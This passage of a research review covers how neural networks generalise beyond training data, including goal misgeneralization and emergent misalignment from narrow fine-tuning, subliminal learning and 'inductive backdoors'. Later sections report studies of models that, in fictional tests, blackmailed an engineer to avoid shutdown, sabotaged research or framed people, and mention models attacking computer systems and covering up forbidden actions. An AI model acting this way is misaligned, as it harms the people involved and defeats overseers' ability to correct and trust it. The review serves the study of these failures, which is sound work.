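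On twelve-digit sums, the human-like function is wrong 11 per cent of the time, while the other is still wrong only 2 per cent of the time. A third function could copy people perfectly on sums of up to three digits and answer "zero" to anything longer, and no number of extra short sums in the training data would rule it out. Real people might match none of the three, since many would give up on a twelve-digit sum or use pencil and paper.

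When several functions fit the training data about equally well, the data don't fully determine which one a model learns. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine curve. Between −π and π, a ninth-degree polynomial stays within 0.007 of the sine, but at 2π the polynomial is about 12 and the sine is 0. Two models with indistinguishable training losses can continue the curve differently just because their designers encoded the input differently.

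Many functions can fit the same training data, and a learning method's inductive bias determines which one training produces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that if any function could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average. So a method that handles new inputs well must have a bias that suits the functions that actually occur in the world.

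### A preference for simple functions

When a simple function and a complicated one both fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn the simple one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats this as compression that minimizes the length of the function's description plus the log loss on the data. A more complicated function lowers this total only if it reduces the log loss by more than it lengthens the description.

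Suppose it takes 20 more bits, or about 14 nats, to describe slips in each column than to describe a flat allowance. The human-like function saves 0.0018 nats on each recorded sum on average, so it gives the shorter total description after about 8,000 records. With fewer records, a learner of this kind would add correctly. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a partly artificial benchmark, where networks moved from simple features to complex ones along the path the best compressor would take. More data first ruled out crude shortcuts, but in other cases less data helped because it kept the networks from learning complicated, unreliable cues.

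A bias toward simple rules doesn't necessarily make a model behave like people. Correct addition is simpler than addition with human mistakes, so a model trained on too few examples of those mistakes may add more accurately than the people it imitates.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a critical survey, identifies a gap in the theory of how this bias towards simplicity helps models generalise. Classical learning theory measures the simplicity of a whole class of models and proves that simple classes generalise. Newer explanations measure the simplicity of a single trained model, but nobody has proved that models that are simple in this sense generalise. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) discusses evidence that the bias also depends on a network's design, changing with the activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output. The bias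 can also be harmful, for example by making it difficult for networks that represent images to reproduce sharp edges.

### Straight lines and constant answers

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. They trained the networks on curves and tested them outside the training range. Along any direction away from zero, the outputs almost immediately became a straight line (R² above 0.99), so the networks failed to continue quadratics, cosines and square roots.

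ReLU networks continued straight-line functions correctly when the training data covered every direction from zero. Addition is such a function, so a ReLU network that received two numbers as quantities could extend its sums to twelve digits, though this is guaranteed only if the training data also includes negative numbers. The guarantee doesn't apply to language models, because they receive digits as tokens.

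Later work has narrowed the result. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that people often overstate it, since the proof covers only ReLU networks under an idealised form of training. They also measured a network of GELU units, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other, but the whole network grew on both sides. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found an exception near zero, where the curve is quadratic.

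Layer normalisation rescales the activity inside a network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that very wide networks with even one such layer give bounded outputs however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets make the outputs grow without limit. In their tests, the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off, even when the true function was a straight line that kept rising. Language models contain normalisation layers throughout, so straight-line extrapolation is probably a poor guide to how they behave far from their training data.

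The proof also depends on how training finds the weights, so the data and architecture alone aren't enough to get the guarantee. Ziomek and colleagues show that a normalised network can have other weights that fit the data equally well and still produce outputs of any size.

The other older result is that outputs drift towards one constant answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved closer to the best single answer to give for every input. For a classifier, that is the overall frequency of each label. The researchers traced the drift to the networks' later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the fixed constants in each layer dominated the output.

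If drivers carry on in 80 per cent of all recorded situations, a driving model with this tendency would give "carry on" a probability near 0.8 at a broken signal. That is close to how often drivers carry on overall, but they may do so much more or less often at broken signals.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they involve different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues made a few numbers much larger than any in training. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images, for instance by adding noise or replacing photographs with sketches. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (ones altered to fool the network), and they don't claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. A developer also can't count on a network becoming less confident as inputs get stranger. Rocha and colleagues found that groups of networks trained on a mathematical wave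 pattern gave confident wrong answers far from the training data, including where the correct rule would have determined the answer.

### Equal scores on familiar tests

Even with these tendencies, a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can depend heavily on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language network, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same human-labelled examples and the same initial BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new sentence pairs similar to the training examples, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of the pairs on average.

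McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19, while guessing would give 50. Many runs behaved as if one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words, a rule that usually works on the training data.

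Chance didn't decide the result when the original sentence was passive, as all 100 runs made the same mistake and scored 4 per cent or less. The runs did differ on the swaps, and *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that those that generalised well and those that did not lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that gradually changing the weights of one kind into those of the other would raise the training loss along the way.

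BERT is tiny by today's standards, and there is some evidence that larger models vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their random choices. Late in training, only the larger models became more alike again. But the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on frequent ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs at five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and still identified outliers. We would expect models to agree on ordinary text, where data are plentiful, but that is weak evidence that they will agree on sentences built so that two rules that usually give the same answer give different ones.

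Changing a model's architecture can have as much effect as changing the seed. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) introduces Labyrinth, a benchmark that keeps training and test situations strictly separate. The imitators learned from the shortest routes through 100 small mazes, then had to solve 100 mazes with different walls.

| Behavioural cloning on Labyrinth | Training mazes solved | New mazes solved |
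|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 37% | 2% |
| Standard network, trained ten times as long | 100% | 34% |
| ResNet-18, a stronger network | 100% | 53% |

The bottom two imitators tie on the training mazes, so their results there give no reason to prefer either. Even the better one fails on nearly half the new mazes, although the same program generated both sets. The imitators learned from a path-finding program rather than a person, so the benchmark can show whether an imitator has learned the task, but not whether it keeps a person's habits.

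Older benchmarks often hid this kind of failure. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to build up speed and climb a hill. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it blindly from 100 new starts. The replays scored −104.87, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task.

A model can also predict accurately by using different rules for different cases. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits well even in solar systems it hadn't encountered. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. The forces it predicted did not resemble Newton's law, and the law they implied differed between subsets of the data. This shows that learning to predict orbits well hadn't given the model a bias towards Newton's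 law when it had to learn a related task. The original model could still have contained something like that law, because fine-tuning itself changes a model.

### Copying an effect of the action

An imitator can also score well by relying on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings that show the dashboard, the light predicts braking very well, so a model can learn to brake when the light is on. Once the model is driving, the light stays off until the model itself brakes, so the car doesn't stop. A model trained without seeing the dashboard has to learn from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

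To test this, de Haan and colleagues also showed imitators the demonstrator's previous action. In the video game Pong, they printed it as a symbol on the screen. The imitator then predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played. In other tasks, imitators shown the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those that weren't, or never matched them.

The same pattern appears in earlier results from a driving simulation based on the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where one imitator could see the car's recent path and the other could not.

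| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but all three driving measures support the same conclusion. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so the recent past predicts a person's next action very well, even though it is a poor reason for taking that action. Held-out error can't reveal the problem because the light and the braking also occur together in the held-out recordings.

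Researchers disagree about whether this shortcut is a separate problem or a form of the compounding error described earlier. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the known cases and concludes that, under either name, it "remains a standing hazard of imitation learning". Each case has needed its own fix, except where developers used the general remedy of asking the expert again, as in DAgger. In one set-up the paper analyses, copying the input is the exact solution to the training problem, so more data of the same kind would never remove the shortcut.

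Recent robot controllers that take spoken or written instructions have a similar weakness. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the object named in the instruction, and the controllers carried on with the original task. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the success rate of two well-known controllers fell to zero once objects had moved more than 0.2 units from their usual place, and arms still reached for the usual place. These robots competently carry out a familiar movement in the wrong situation, rather than drifting towards a cautious average.

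*Colosseum V2* (2026) reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning. The success rate of π0.5, the controller that did better in Cowling's ball-and-basket study, fell by 64 per cent of its original value on two-armed tasks, and by 91 per cent when random words replaced the instruction. The success rate of a simpler controller called ACT hardly changed, probably because it didn't use the instructions. A model that doesn't use its instructions can therefore pass a test of robustness to rewording.

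*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes robot models' reliance on features irrelevant to the task, such as the camera angle, to the way developers assemble training data. They combine many smaller collections, each with little variety and very different from the others, so these features become good predictors of what the robot should do. Adding more data doesn't help if every collection keeps its own accidental pattern.

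### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of underdetermination involves an agent trained by reinforcement learning, not imitation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent on a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

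A replication in *CoinRun* (2023) shows that the coin had little effect on the agent's behaviour. The trained agent picked up the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, mostly because it was in the agent's path. A program that chose only among rightward moves and jumps picked it up in 55.5 per cent.

Fixing this took only small changes to the training levels. Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the coin much more often when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was also enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

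Other cases were harder to repair or to predict. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner learned to run to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the cases where the choice was clear, although nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape.

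Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when rare examples are too rare to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If levels that distinguish the two goals make up a fraction ε of training or less, training can stop even though the agent pursues the wrong goal in all of them. The same arithmetic applies to the broken signals, which also hardly affected the average. The theorem describes the worst case that training permits. Training can do better, as it did for the agent that recovered when 2 per cent of its training levels were varied.

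One proposed remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese then gets more and more levels where the cheese is somewhere else. In theory this rules out the wrong goal, and in small grid worlds it worked better than ordinary training, though not every time. The method requires a simulator that can produce levels that expose the wrong goal, and a reliable reward in each of them. For a model that imitates people, the closest equivalent is Cohen and colleagues' method, in which the model asks the human when its hypotheses about what the human would do disagree.

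### Can the data pin down the function?

In Zack Davis's 2024 dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, two characters debate what to conclude from examples like these. Simplicia argues that training data can pin down the intended function. Doomimir replies that functions learned for messy tasks will have "weird squiggles", places where they go wrong on inputs that nobody tested.

Simplicia's best example is a small network that learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, and correctly answered sums it had not trained on. She adds that two word-embedding programs, which represent words as lists of numbers, learned nearly the same relations between words despite being trained on different texts. Language models and image generators also work, although the vast majority of possible programs produce neither English nor pictures. The argument that training must fail because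 bad functions outnumber good ones would also imply that networks never generalise, which these examples contradict.

She is right about the counting argument, because training doesn't pick functions at random. But her positive examples concern new cases of a familiar kind. The unseen clock sums came from the same small table as the training sums, and common words occur in any large collection of text. Fehlauer and colleagues' models agreed less on rare words, and McCoy and colleagues' runs gave different results on sentences where the usual shortcut fails. Her examples support the claim that data can determine the function a model learns where the data are varied, but they don't show what happens elsewhere.

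Simplicia also cites an experiment in which a network learned to read handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any particular wrong one. She takes this as a hint that human raters' mistakes might do only a little damage. Random mistakes do average out, but Doomimir worries about mistakes that people make consistently. If most people forget to carry in a certain kind of sum, the wrong answer becomes the most common label. The experiment is also evidence against faithful imitation, because if people's mistakes are scattered, a model that always gives its most likely answer will add better than any of them.

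Doomimir cites adversarial examples, which do exist, as evidence for squiggles. Simplicia answers that many of them exploit patterns that help to classify images but that people don't notice. This matters for anyone trying to fix the problem, since it suggests that networks are responding to something real in the data. But it makes no difference to whether models behave like people, because a model that relies on patterns people can't see will give answers that people wouldn't.

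They disagree most about the coin. Simplicia says the failure was unsurprising given the training, and that a few varied levels fixed it. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted it *in advance*, and expects thousands of similar failures inside language models. The fix supports Simplicia, but Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary because they had set up the coincidence themselves. With the yellow gem, no one could have predicted from the training data which way the agent would go. This evidence gives little support to Doomimir's larger claim that such failures become deadly in powerful systems. In most of the failures here, a model misread a sentence, a car got stuck or an arm grasped at nothing, and the agents that competently pursued the wrong goal did so in simple games.

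Some behaviour on unfamiliar inputs does seem predictable. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a model's internal workings to predict whether its answers will be correct after a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices. This only partly answers Doomimir, because researchers have to think of a change before they can use the method to predict whether the model will fail on it.

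## Can training on a narrow set of examples change behaviour everywhere?

Supervised fine-tuning often uses only a few thousand examples, which don't show the model how to answer other kinds of requests. Researchers can ask a model the same unrelated questions before and after fine-tuning to measure how far the effects of imitating those examples spread. In most of the experiments below, language models wrote the training replies, so the fine-tuned model learns to imitate a model that someone has told to behave in a certain way. These experiments are good tests of how training on a few examples spreads, but they provide weaker evidence about the effects of imitating people.

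### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned (roughly, malicious or harmful) on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 that they had registered in advance. So even these models usually answered normally. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, as the most affected.

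Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not change either when the training requests said it was for a security course. This second control is more informative because these models learned to write nearly the same text as the models that did change, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed.

Researchers at OpenAI then found the same effect with training data other than code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained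 on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written reply, so the model can't simply have absorbed the tone of text showing bad behaviour.

Fine-tuning on data that people had produced naturally was much less harmful. Wang and colleagues found that it caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A developer who trains a model on a small set of human replies therefore has less reason to worry than the insecure-code result suggests, unless a substantial share of the replies are bad. In training sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per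 cent of the health answers, or 75 per cent of the code examples, were bad.

Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, described in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), later harmless training only hid the problem. Their models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training examples. A score near zero may therefore partly reflect which questions the testers asked.

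### Old bird names and strings of numbers

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) describes a case that involves no malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss this example in *The Persona Selection Model*. The bird names contain no information about states, but the names and the answer belong to the same period. One answer can't show how often this happens, but it is evidence against explaining such changes purely as a breakdown of safety training, which has little to do with the number of American states. The "backdoors" in the title are behaviours that appear only when the input contains some cue, so ordinary testing can miss them.

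In that case a reader who knew the result could at least see the connection. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud and colleagues found a transfer with no visible connection. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on those sequences, which never mention cats.
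4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answered "cat" or made cat puns. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small versions of the open models Qwen and Gemma.

A short calculation makes this less mysterious. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + *d*, where *d* is a small change that includes the liking for cats. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this move and the teacher's change is

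*d*ᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

So a small step of imitation never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and usually moves it some way in the same direction, whether the input is about animals or numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. The argument assumes that both models start from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. The argument fits best when the teacher has been fine-tuned. If the teacher only has an instruction about cats in its prompt, its weights are the same as the student's, so the calculation is only suggestive.

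In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both models. Transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. Random noise has no meaning, so this suggests that the signal depends on accidental features of the weights, much as we would expect from the calculation.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. That explanation is hard to check for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, if two collections of numbers can look alike to any reader but have different effects on a model, reading the training data isn't enough to know what the model will learn from it.

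### The character explanation

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give the leading explanation of the first two results. A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of author and character, real and fictional. On their account, post-training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the model then writes. On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character in every respect, including ones the example doesn't show.

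Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to its replies coming from a careful assistant and 0.1 per cent to their coming from a saboteur. The careful assistant leaves a security hole in 2 per cent of programs and the saboteur in 50 per cent. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 25, so three of them raise the probability of a saboteur to 94 per cent. But if the request asks for insecure code to show a class, either character would supply it, so the odds don't change. Nobody has shown that gradient training performs this calculation, but its predictions match the results of both of Betley and colleagues' controls.

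Developers have used this idea to create a remedy called inoculation prompting. They keep the bad replies in the training data but change the requests to ask for those replies explicitly, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. The explanation also applies to training on descriptions of behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on text that said, in many different wordings, that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

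Most insecure code comes from ordinary programmers who made a mistake, and few of them admire dictators. If the model's behaviour reflected how common each kind of author is, training on insecure code should have made it careless rather than malicious. But language models also train on stories, where villains are far more common than they are among programmers. A model can therefore reproduce the associations in its training text and still behave very differently from the people who usually do the task it was trained on.

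### Evidence from inside the models

Wang and colleagues looked for the characters in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks that activity into features, each active on only a few inputs. Of the 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then steered the original model by adding each feature to its activity, and steered the misaligned models by subtracting the same features.

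Ten features stood out in both tests. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. The toxic persona feature was also a more sensitive measure than the questions. Its activation rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Some of the reasoning models wrote about playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their intermediate steps.

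Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features. The matches included recurring stories about villains and domination, which partly supports the suspicion about fiction.

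Nadaf tried to find the structure before any bad training. He had an open model with 14 billion parameters read the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing them as careful. Since the reply was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. The differences for medicine, code and two other subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as expected by chance. Removing the directions of these differences from the model's activity during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions Nadaf had found to the model without the bad training produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent.

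Adding the directions provides stronger evidence than removing them. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the zero result may only mean that the model had no bad behaviour to generalise.

### Other explanations

Narrow fine-tuning can cause general misalignment even in a model that has had no safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It started with a few specific problems but no general misalignment, and training on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* says in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment", but this seems not to be the full explanation. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, the version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary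 version, so safety training seems to offer some protection there.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also describes features that become less active when a model is trained on bad examples. Restoring some of these features re-aligned the model, but suppressing the same ones in an aligned model often had little effect. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that features related to safety and to being an assistant had weakened. These findings are compatible with the character explanation if the Assistant character weakens as the villain gets stronger.

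*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. If so, a misaligned model's answers to questionnaires should differ less from role to role. *Knowingly Wrong* instead attributes the harm to training a model to assert things that contradict its beliefs. That explanation could apply to all the wrong-answer experiments, but not obviously to the bird names, which were once correct.

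Nadaf tested the character explanation against a simpler one, in which training changes whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect other behaviour. He spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects instead of one. If the model infers what kind of person wrote the advice, the four-subject mixture should cause more misalignment, because it is stronger evidence of a bad adviser. The mixture did produce more misalignment than he could explain by combining four separately trained models and allowing for the variety of the data.

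Two of his other results fit poorly with the character explanation. The first training step on ordinary, harmless conversation pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. Betley and colleagues' central control also failed in this model. After full training, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time if the code was framed as educational, and 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time if it was plain insecure code. A 14-billion-parameter model may be too small for the framing to have much effect. But the control is the best single reason to believe that the implied motive matters, so it would be useful to know which models it holds in.

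The character explanation doesn't seem to account for subliminal learning, because a reader couldn't tell from the numbers what kind of character wrote them. Subliminal learning doesn't seem to contradict the character explanation, but the plainer account explains this case better.

### How far a lesson spreads

Narrow training affects behaviour unevenly, and researchers can partly predict how. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow training. From those recordings alone, they could predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be after the training. So part of the unevenness was already present in the model before the narrow training.

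Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple relation between the strength of the lesson and its spread. They trained five open models on unsafe or excessively flattering answers in one subject, then measured how often the behaviour appeared there (*p*) and in a second subject (*p′*). After converting both rates into positions on a bell curve, where 16 per cent becomes −1, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1, the results fell close to a straight line:

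Φ⁻¹(*p′*) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The conversion, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 16 per cent of the time, and a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31 per cent of the time.

Different models often shared nearly the same line for a given pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread to other subjects mainly by weakening the trained behaviour itself. The line predicted fairly well the results for models that Mukherjee and colleagues had left out when fitting it, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattery. There were exceptions,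 such as one model in which unsafe sports advice carried over to medicine much less than it did in the other four.

Training only some of the layers did change the slope. From medical to DIY advice, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Two models trained on the same examples can therefore behave alike on the subject of those examples but differently on another. Flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers were trained.

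### Teaching good behaviour

Training on good advice might change a model's behaviour in other situations, as training on bad advice can. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. In one fictional test, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and found an engineer's secret that it could use for blackmail. Similar tests gave it chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several collections of examples and measured how often it took these harmful actions.

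| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Took the bait |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that discuss ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

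The constitution is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks, whereas in the tests the model itself can act, using software tools. Training on the advice examples still worked as well as training on a collection 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit, where training on dilemmas resembling the tests had not reduced misbehaviour.

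The 10,000 examples of perfect behaviour seem to have been the model's own replies with the bad ones filtered out, which would explain why they achieved so little. If Sonnet 4 also misbehaved about 22 per cent of the time in those dilemmas, it already behaved well in the other 78 per cent, and keeping only those replies changes the distribution by just −log 0.78, or 0.25 nats per conversation. Under the character explanation, such replies provide almost no new information about the Assistant's character. An insecure program from a careful assistant, or a reply that explains why blackmail is wrong, provides much more.

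Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them written to resemble the tests. Training on a large collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. They think the original failure happened because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so in an unfamiliar situation with tools the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from stories. The misconduct rate was even higher when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, but it also suggests that part of the good behaviour depended on the name.

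Two other studies had favourable results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in conversations of several turns and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), training on one narrow area of safety in the spirit of any of four ethical systems improved behaviour in many other areas. But the ranking of the four systems could change as the tests became less like the training examples, so familiar tests didn't reliably identify the best system for unfamiliar ones.

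OpenAI had less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model on documents about AIs behaving badly or well. The bad documents worsened its behaviour on tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and tool use, the kind of document made no substantial difference.

Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the character explanation, is also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic was investigating real misconduct by its models, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had tested three kinds of fictional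 dilemma and run an audit, mostly on models from 2025, and said they had no systematic evidence about larger models. Even if their result is correct, it may be a poor guide to what most such training achieves.

### Why some lessons spread and others don't

Whether a lesson spreads is better explained by what the examples imply about the speaker than by whether the lesson is good or bad. Both good and bad lessons have spread in some cases and not in others. The implied speaker accounts for the effect of educational framing in GPT-4o, for inoculation prompting and for the gap between 15 and 3 per cent in Kutasov and colleagues' table. This explanation clearly fails for Nadaf's smaller model and for the number sequences. It is also easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. Few people would have guessed that training on bird names would change a model's answer about the number of states, although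 the connection is obvious once someone points it out.

The disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI over documents may simply come from differences in later training. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which rewarded the same sort of behaviour. OpenAI followed its documents with training in reasoning, which probably did little to reinforce what the model had learned from them. The documents and models also differed. Researchers could test whether the later training matters by training two copies of one model on the same documents, then giving each copy one of the two kinds of later training.

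## Do models trained on human choices still match people in new experiments?

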